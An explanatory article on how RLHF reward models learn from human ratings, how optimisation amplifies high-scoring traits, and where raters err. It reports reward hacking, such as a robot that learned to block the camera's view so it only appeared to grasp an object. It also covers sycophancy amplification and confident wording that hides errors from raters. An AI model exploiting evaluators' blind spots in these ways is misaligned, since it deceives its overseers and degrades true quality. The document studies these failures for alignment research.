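# How reward models trained on human ratings select among model outputs

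## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. People compare outputs, each of which is a complete response to a prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each output a numerical score. Further training then shifts the language model towards outputs that score highly. The method suits tasks such as summarising or giving advice, where people can often recognise a good result but can't write a rule that defines one.

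A reward model's scores can only be as good as the human judgments it is trained on. A person who cannot fully check an output judges it partly by how it looks, and the reward model will reproduce that bias when scoring outputs no person ever sees. Every step of the procedure affects whether the trained model ends up favouring outputs that look good over outputs that are good.

### One prompt, two summaries

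Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, and the next day they will cycle half an hour to the beach, where the weather will be too poor for swimming. Summary A of this post mentions the first date, the cycling, his nerves and his wish for tips. Summary B mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and the question of what to bring and do.

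A rater, meaning a person who judges outputs for training or evaluation, reads the post and both summaries and picks one. If the rater picks A, the training data records that choice but not the reasons for it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a rater may be weighing helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity all at once, while the reward model receives only the choice. Some projects collect rankings to save time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

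### From choices to scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that produces a single number r for a prompt and an output. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates who will win. If summary A scores 1.2 and summary B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

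Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the scores above and A chosen, the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31 and the correction to the scores almost three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27 per unit of gap). Unexpected choices therefore move the scores most. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted certainty at 95% however wide the gap. This covers random slips but not an error that most raters share, because such an error looks the same as a preference in the data.

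The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Adding 10 to both summaries' scores doesn't change it, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove the stronger result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and that they also imply the same best policy under the training objective described below. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

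A high score does not mean an output is good, because even if every summary of a post is wrong, one of them still scores highest. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably raters pick one output over the other, not how much better it is. The gap can be wide because everyone notices a trivial flaw, while a serious error has no effect on it if nobody notices.

### Putting the score to use

A language model can be seen as a policy: a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The starting model is the policy before any optimisation against the reward, typically a model that has already learned to imitate human-written examples. Reinforcement learning changes this policy so as to maximise

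average learned reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(p/q) over the trained policy's outputs, where p is the probability the trained policy gives an output and q is the probability the starting model gave it. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the trained policy always wrote summary A for the beach post, and the starting model wrote it one time in a hundred, the divergence on that prompt would be log 100, about 4.6. The constant β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and Rafailov, with their colleagues, all use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal, so in their papers a large β means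 weak optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

The classic algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole summary, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, predicts the result. If the summary does better than predicted, PPO raises the probability of its tokens (words or word fragments), and if it does worse, PPO lowers it. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model. GRPO draws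 several outputs for the same prompt and judges each only relative to the others, as before. It does this by subtracting the group's mean reward from each output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. It draws N outputs from the starting model, scores them all, and returns the highest scorer. For the beach post with N = 16, it would generate sixteen summaries and keep one. This selection produces a new distribution over outputs, and a standard formula gives its KL divergence from the starting model as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so even a very large N keeps the new distribution fairly close to the starting model.

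Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its derivation begins with the policy that exactly solves the objective above. Write π₀ for the starting model's probabilities and π for the solution's:

π(output) = π₀(output) × e^(β r(output)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. PPO approximates this solution by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the equation for the reward:

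r(output) = (1/β) log[π(output)/π₀(output)] + (1/β) log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopelessly expensive. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences within a prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the two policies and the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ( (1/β) { log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] } ).

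At the start, π equals π₀, and the implied chance that a rater prefers summary A is 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With β = 1, the implied chance rises to 80%. With β = 0.1, it rises to only 53%, and the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow about a million-fold, rather than fourfold, to reach 80%. As in PPO, β sets how far the policy must move to account for a given strength of preference.

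Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarisation and short dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, since the policy does not have to generate outputs during training. Yang and colleagues note that in offline methods like this, the feedback stays fixed while the policy changes, so it may come to cover the policy's new outputs poorly. DPO also still depends on what raters reward. It expresses the learned reward through the ratio of the two policies, and a rater's mistaken choice affects the policy through the same Bradley-Terry formula.

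### True quality, approval and learned reward

The procedure involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Developers want true quality, which is how good an output is by the standard they care about, such as correctness as an expert with unlimited time would judge it. They collect approval, which is a rater's judgment that an output is good or correct, whether or not it is. They optimise the learned reward, which is the reward model's score.

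Raters can approve of a poor output because they miss something. A summary in which the couple plan to go swimming would read just as smoothly as A or B, and a rater would catch the mistake only by going back to the post. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers were able to fix this because they knew the evaluators were having trouble judging depth, so they added thick white lines to the scene to help them.

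Rating instructions can also make the labels differ from what researchers want, even when raters make no mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The raters also had to guess the intentions of the strangers who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

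The learned reward can also depart from approval because it is a statistical fit. Stiennon and colleagues observe that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters and tested them on others, the models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. Oprea and Bâra fitted ten language models to HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Using the text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking skill where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the shortfall arises because raters often disagree with one another, so no model could reach 100%. These figures also measure only how well the learned reward tracks approval, so even a model that predicted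 every choice could reproduce all the raters' mistakes.

### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a movement that is hard to define with a handwritten reward. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people were more consistent when comparing.

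Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation, using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, with about 40 contractors as raters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

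These headline results measure raters' approval, but there is some evidence that true quality rose too. On tasks where an output should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is a favourable test, though, because raters can check such outputs against the prompt.

### Human-trained reward models in 2026

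Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics with short answers and for code, training often uses automatic verifiers, which compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. In an August 2026 survey of the field, Yang and colleagues argue that the need for a learned evaluator depends on whether the particular task has an easy check, not on its subject area. Open-ended writing usually has no such check, and in many other tasks a program can check only some parts.

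Where no verifier exists, an AI judge can do much of the rater's work. The judge is a language model that grades outputs, often against a rubric, which is an explicit list of criteria. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge reads the question, the output and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as met, partly met or not met. The reward is a weighted sum of the marks. In the *MatrixReward* (2026) experiments, one model writes three to five rubrics for each of 2,560 prompts, a second model judges, and GRPO trains a third on eight outputs per prompt, with no person scoring any of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge itself on the median marks of several leading models. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weakness of such rubrics is that their criteria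 can be well formed but poorly grounded in the facts of the task and the ways an answer can fail.

Reward models fitted to human choices remain in use alongside these methods. Oprea and Bâra list training, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation among their current roles, and Yang and colleagues cite recent reward models built on human annotations. The survey classifies sources of supervision rather than whole training pipelines, so it does not show how much any given developer still relies on human comparisons. It suggests that they matter most for work that no program can check, some of which is also hard for a person to check. Yang and colleagues class AI judges, along with learned reward models, as human-grounded, because their criteria trace back to preferences, annotations and standards that people supplied.

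## How optimisation shifts a model towards high-scoring outputs

Once the reward model is trained and no longer changes, each output has a fixed score, which includes any bias the raters passed on. Under the standard training objective, optimisation multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a weight that depends only on this score. A trait that goes along with high scores therefore becomes more common, whether or not any rater meant to reward it.

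### Reweighting the starting model

For each prompt, the policy that best meets the training objective is the one from which DPO begins:

π(output) = π₀(output) × e^(β r(output)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(β r) over the outputs of the starting model π₀. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective. For any candidate policy q, this gives

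objective(q) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q ‖ π).

The first term is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the maximum is at q = π.

Under this formula, optimisation multiplies the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities by e^(β × score difference). At β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring output's probability to the other's by about 2.7, and a three-point lead multiplies it by about 20. Two outputs with the same score keep their original ratio, however much they differ in true quality.

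*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same update describes training on human preferences and training on automatic checks of correctness, which differ only in the source of the reward r. The Bayesian view also makes it easy to see a weakness of the update, which gives a mistaken score as much weight as a correct one.

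### How much a trait spreads

Suppose 30% of the starting model's outputs for a prompt are wrong but persuasive, and the reward model scores these 1. The other 70% are right and score 0. At β = 1, each wrong output gets a weight of e, or 2.72, and each right output a weight of 1. Z is then 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52, and the share of wrong outputs rises to 0.82 / 1.52, or 54%. At β = 2 the share is 76%, and at β = 5 it is 98%.

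Shapira and colleagues give the general rule. Let g be 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(g, e^(β r)) / Z,

where the covariance and Z both refer to the starting model's outputs. The derivation is short. Write w for the weight e^(β r). The trait's new frequency is the average of g × w divided by the average of w, and its old frequency is the average of g. Subtracting one from the other leaves a covariance divided by the average weight. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36, and dividing by 1.52 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

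A trait can covary with the score without causing it. If outputs with more facts score higher and also tend to be longer, the trained model will write longer outputs, even if the reward model's scores do not depend on length.

When β is small, e^(β r) is close to 1 + β r, and the rule reduces to

change ≈ β × Cov(g, r) = β × p(1 − p) × reward gap,

where p is the trait's frequency in the starting model. The reward gap is the mean learned reward of outputs with the trait minus that of outputs without it. In the example the gap is 1 and p(1 − p) is 0.21. At β = 0.1, the approximation predicts a rise of 2.1 points, which matches the exact figure. At β = 1 it predicts 51% instead of 54%, and at β = 5 it gives an impossible 135%.

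Under weak optimisation, the sign of the reward gap determines whether a trait becomes more frequent. Shapira and colleagues prove this for a whole set of prompts. They take the covariance between trait and reward within each prompt, then average it across prompts. If the average is positive, the trait becomes more frequent over some range of β above zero. The theorem doesn't specify how wide that range is. Because the covariance is taken within prompts, it isn't affected if the reward model scores every answer to an easy question highly.

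### Best-of-N selects by rank

Best-of-N has a formula of the same kind, with ranks in place of scores. Let U be an output's quantile, meaning the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher than it does. An output wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and it could be any one of the N draws. Best-of-N therefore multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). For N = 4, an output at the median gets a weight of 0.5, one at the 90th percentile gets 2.9, and the very best gets 4. The change in a trait's frequency is

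N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Shapira and colleagues note that this describes the sampling procedure exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes an ideal that training only approximates. The weight is also capped, so best-of-N can make a trait at most N times as common, however high outputs with that trait score.

The proof assumes that no two draws tie, but in the example with two scores, all the wrong outputs share the top quantile. Putting U = 1 into the formula would give 85% as the share of selected outputs that are wrong when N = 4. The true share is 76%, because the selected output is right only if all four draws are right, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%.

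That is the same share as at β = 2. With only two score levels, the effect of any selection by score is determined by how much it multiplies the odds of the higher level, which is about 7.4 in both cases. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* works through a similar case with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N returns the lower-scoring output with probability 1/2^N, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2. The usual formula for the divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, grows without limit, so it badly overstates how far the policy has moved when the starting model has few distinct outputs.

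With more score levels, the two methods can diverge. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a prompt with three possible outputs. The starting model produces the first two with a probability of 49% each, and their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the reward model overvalues. The learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The reward looks informative on the two common outputs because it ranks the better one higher.

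Best-of-N picks the poor third output whenever it is drawn, which happens about half the time with 35 draws. Exponential reweighting depends on how far the third output's score exceeds the best output's. That lead is only 0.02, so β must reach about 160 before the third output is as likely as the best one. As β increases, average true quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 near β = 30, then falls to 0.43 by β = 300.

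This contrast fits a finding in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) that best-of-N has a nearly optimal win rate at a given KL divergence. The win rate is how often the selected output scores higher than one from the starting model. It doesn't depend on how much higher the output scores, so it suits a method that selects by rank.

### When the average score misleads

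A positive reward gap for wrong outputs is an obvious danger, but a reward model can also select wrong outputs when right ones have the higher average score. Suppose again that 30% of outputs are wrong, but that scores are now normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for right outputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for wrong ones. Wrong outputs might vary more because some contain errors that anyone would spot, while others are unusually persuasive.

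If r is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(βr) is e^(βμ + β²σ²/2). This average is e^(β/2 + β²/8) for the right outputs and e^(β²/2) for the wrong ones. The right outputs have the larger average weight until β reaches 4/3, after which the wrong outputs do. The wrong outputs' share falls from 30% to 27% at β = 1, returns to 30% at β = 4/3 and reaches 74% at β = 3. With best-of-N, their share also falls at first and then rises as N increases.

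| Optimisation | Wrong share, two scores | Wrong share, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 27% |
| β = 2 | 76% | 41% |
| β = 3 | 90% | 74% |
| Best of 2 | 51% | 23% |
| Best of 4 | 76% | 24% |
| Best of 16 | almost 100% | 39% |
| Best of 64 | almost 100% | 64% |

Shapira and colleagues prove a lemma that explains the reversal. At any β, a trait's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the policy at that β, not under the starting model. Reweighting changes this covariance. It raises the mean score of a normally distributed group by β times the group's variance, so the wrong outputs' mean rises four times as fast as the right outputs' mean. The two means are equal at β = 2/3. Beyond that point, the wrong outputs score higher on average than the right ones, and their share grows. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.5,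 the means would never meet, and the wrong share at β = 3 would be 9%.

The reward model in this example picks the right output from a mixed pair 67% of the time. That figure describes typical outputs, but the result of strong selection depends on the few that score highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that at N = 64 about half of selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. In one of their simulations, the score ranked outputs correctly about 83% of the time, yet the quality of the selected outputs still fell once N was large enough. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the opposite case, a reward model that ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly but misranks the rest. Such a model comes close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL divergence.

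Rare high scores can also favour good outputs. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every output with the bad trait scores 1, a few of the others score much higher, and the rest score 0. If 30% of outputs have the trait, and 1% of the others score 5, the trait's share rises to 39% at β = 0.5 but falls to about 1% at β = 2. A reward gap measured on the starting model therefore predicts whether a small amount of optimisation will make the trait more or less common, but with a large amount the prediction can be wrong in either direction.

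Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when best-of-N will turn. If right outputs have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread, the highest-scoring wrong output catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in deviations)²) ).

This estimate gives only the rough scale of the best N. For the example above, it gives 1.6, and the wrong share is lowest at N = 2. The estimate is very sensitive to the spread of the wrong outputs. If their deviation were 0.7 instead of 1, the estimate would be 23, and if it were 0.6, the estimate would be about 270,000, which is too large for the problem to be noticed in practice.

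It is less clear whether real reward models have this flaw. Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score 10,000 stored outputs per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Correct outputs had a higher mean score, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance, and in some settings accuracy fell as N grew. Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few, all in code generation. However, they had only 32 outputs per prompt, and according to their own analysis, a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores is almost undetectable until N approaches 1,000. The two results are compatible, because a wider spread of scores among incorrect outputs may reduce accuracy only at values of N larger than anyone uses.

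Gui and colleagues prove that, as best-of-N optimisation strengthens, the curve of true quality cannot turn more often than the curve of true quality against score rank. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state that under best-of-N or exponential reweighting, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, whatever the true reward looks like. That seems too strong. Suppose an output is right if its score lies between the median and the 99th percentile, or in the top 0.001%, and is wrong otherwise. Best-of-N is then right 49% of the time at N = 1, 92% at N = 5, 1% at N = 1,000 and nearly always at N = 1,000,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again, which the result from Gui and colleagues allows.

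The KL penalty gives only limited protection against extreme scores. Suppose a faulty reward model gives one output in a billion a score of a million points. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains 10,000 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15, less than for best-of-2. The other 99% of its outputs are unchanged, so its true quality has barely moved. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. The paper also finds that when errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high quality. The reward models examined in the paper looked light-tailed.

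That is reassuring only if the errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. The normal distributions in the example above are also light-tailed, yet selection still favours the wrong outputs. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-N can do worse than random choice when normally distributed errors vary most for outputs of low true quality.

### What selection cannot create

For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance rule takes the form

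change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average weight e^(β r) of outputs with the trait and m₀ is that of outputs without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split, and it vanishes at both ends. If no output has the trait, there is nothing for the weights to multiply. If every output has it, the weights raise and lower only outputs that share it, and its frequency stays at 100%. Shapira and colleagues draw a practical conclusion about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Where the starting model gives the same confident answer whatever the user believes, optimisation has almost no agreement to amplify.

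Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so a trait that seems absent may only be very rare. If one output in a million has a trait, and those outputs score one point higher than all the rest, the trait would appear in 2.7 outputs per million at β = 1 and in half of all outputs at a β of about 14. The penalty for the second shift is large, because the resulting policy has a KL divergence of about 6.2 from the starting model. In the ideal account, optimisation at ordinary strength mostly changes the frequency of behaviour that the starting model already shows fairly often.

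### Where real training departs from the ideal

Shapira and colleagues analyse a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that solves the objective exactly. They acknowledge that the approximations used in practice could change the amplification they predict. Z takes too much computation to calculate for a language model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes that only approximate the objective.

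These algorithms also learn only from outputs that the policy generates during training, whereas the reweighting formula applies to every possible output at once. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a group of eight, and until it appears, its score has no direct effect. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical bound showing that making an output likely can take an exponential number of training steps if the starting model is hardly better than random guessing at producing it.

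Sampling can also drive success rates on different prompts towards opposite extremes, which the ideal formula does not allow. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by e^β, so success rates should rise on all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a 360-million-parameter model over 50 passes through a set of school mathematics problems. Under GRPO and a similar algorithm, the model ended up solving most problems either on every sampled attempt or on none. The rewards came from checking answers. In GRPO, a group of outputs that all get the same reward provides no training signal, which happens often with right-or-wrong rewards but seldom with the finely graded scores of a learned reward model. The effect may therefore be weaker in training on human preferences.

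*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some reward errors harm training by policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO, while others are harmless or even helpful. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy, which treats all errors alike, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The ideal account also treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update made for one prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others. If flattering openings score well in replies about poetry, they could become more common in replies about tax, even if no flattering reply about tax was ever scored. A trait can therefore appear on a prompt where it was previously absent. This cannot happen in the ideal case, because the factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is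 zero.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows this kind of sharing in a small experiment. Models had to learn to switch approaches after their own failures, in tasks with different rules. Success under any one rule strengthened the same underlying mechanism for switching. The experiment used GRPO on small models and included a preliminary look at a 7-billion-parameter model, but did not train it. The result still bears on a wider dispute, summarised in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Some researchers find that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the starting model can already do, while others argue that it adds new abilities. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, sharpening is not inherent to reinforcement learning. If the outcome depends on whether successes occur during training, and successes on one task help with another, both sides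 may be describing real cases.

Repeated rounds of training take the policy furthest from the ideal account. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its starting model, the penalty measures only the change made in that round, and the weights multiply across rounds. After K rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀ × e^(Kβ r), as if a single round had used K times the optimisation strength. In the two-score example, three rounds at β = 1 bring the wrong share to 90%. Although no single round looks drastic, the one-in-a-million trait with a one-point lead appears in more than half of all outputs after 14 such rounds.

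*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives this accumulation for image generators and warns that it makes reward hacking more likely. Replacing the reference model gradually instead of all at once slows the accumulation, but only a penalty tied to the original model stops it. The worst failures also tend to be outputs that the starting model almost never gave. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that policies usually exploit a flawed reward through behaviour that was very unlikely at the outset. In its traffic simulation, the policy learned to make cars stop indefinitely on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

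## What human raters miss and what sways them

A rater can choose the worse of two outputs because they miss its flaw, or because they see the flaw but care more about something else. They may also have no stable preference and would choose differently on another day. The label is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Extra time may help a rater find an error, but it can't reveal a stable preference if the rater doesn't have one.

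### Agreement between raters

Researchers often check ratings by counting how often two raters make the same choice. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report 72% agreement for summaries, where guessing would give 50%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers made the same choice as their paid raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Guessing would give 25% on both tasks.

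Later datasets show similar rates of agreement. Four raters with university degrees judged each pair for *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, and their average agreement was 67%. The students who rated outputs for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

Raters can agree much less about specific kinds of error than about whether there is any error at all. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test checked 100 summaries for factual errors. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error, but only 0.19 on whether it distorted something in the source text.

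High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Suppose two raters each pick the better output 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Then suppose that the worse output looks better in 30% of pairs, and that in those pairs each rater picks the worse one 84% of the time. They still agree 73% of the time, but each is now right only 64% of the time.

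Adding raters removes only the random part of the error. In this example, a majority of three is right on 93% of the straightforward pairs and 7% of the deceptive ones, or 67% overall. Even with unlimited raters, the majority would be right on only 70% of pairs. Two panels of three would still agree with each other on 87% of pairs, which looks like a large improvement.

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would rise to about 78% if everyone were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. But it would also rise to about 78% if raters and researchers misjudged the same deceptive pairs, so the result can't rule out shared errors.

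### Experts and crowdworkers

One way to look for such blind spots is to compare crowdworkers with experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs of outputs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The experts, who could call ties, disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

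That is about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of the dataset. On the remaining pairs, at least one group was split, so that group's verdict depends on a tie-breaking rule. Across the rules Jha tried, the share of reversed winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. In a similar comparison on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

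Both groups' labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order because many individual disagreements cancelled out. Jha argues that a reward model is less protected from these disagreements because it learns from individual comparisons, but did not train one to test this. The study has no gold labels, so it doesn't show which group was right when they disagreed.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert who had not seen the crowdworkers' labels agreed with their majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of the items where the crowdworkers were unanimous. This result may not apply to technical answers, because recognising hate speech seldom requires checking facts.

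On some tasks, even experts don't share a standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated conversations and mostly agreed, but the paper treats their remaining differences as reasonable and argues against using expert labels as ground truth.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts to explain how they had scored business proposals, then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have been unable to put their real criteria into words, or they may have rationalised their scores, since they explained them only afterwards.

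### Errors that raters do not see

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, the models followed hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, and for others, to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked errors of several kinds, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind themselves.

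Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew from 5 percentage points for cautious outputs to 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. They also reported fewer outputs that misrepresented information in the request, with gaps of 8, 11 and 17 points respectively.

The crowdworkers had explicit instructions to look for these errors, so the gap suggests that they missed them rather than ignored them. The researchers are not a neutral standard, because they knew what they were testing and may have been stricter. A wider gap could also mean that assertive outputs contained more errors to miss. But neither explanation easily accounts for the cautious outputs. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in these than in ordinary outputs, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

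A general bad impression can also lead raters to report errors that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other output more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in it, even though their instructions said to judge facts independently of the prompt.

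For code, Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers. ChatGPT's answers contained errors 52% of the time, yet people preferred them to the human answers in 39% of cases. These figures alone don't show how often people preferred a wrong answer, since almost half of ChatGPT's answers had no errors.

### Errors that count for little

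A rater who sees an error may still prefer the output that contains it. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered ratings of overall quality. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, while another rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects.

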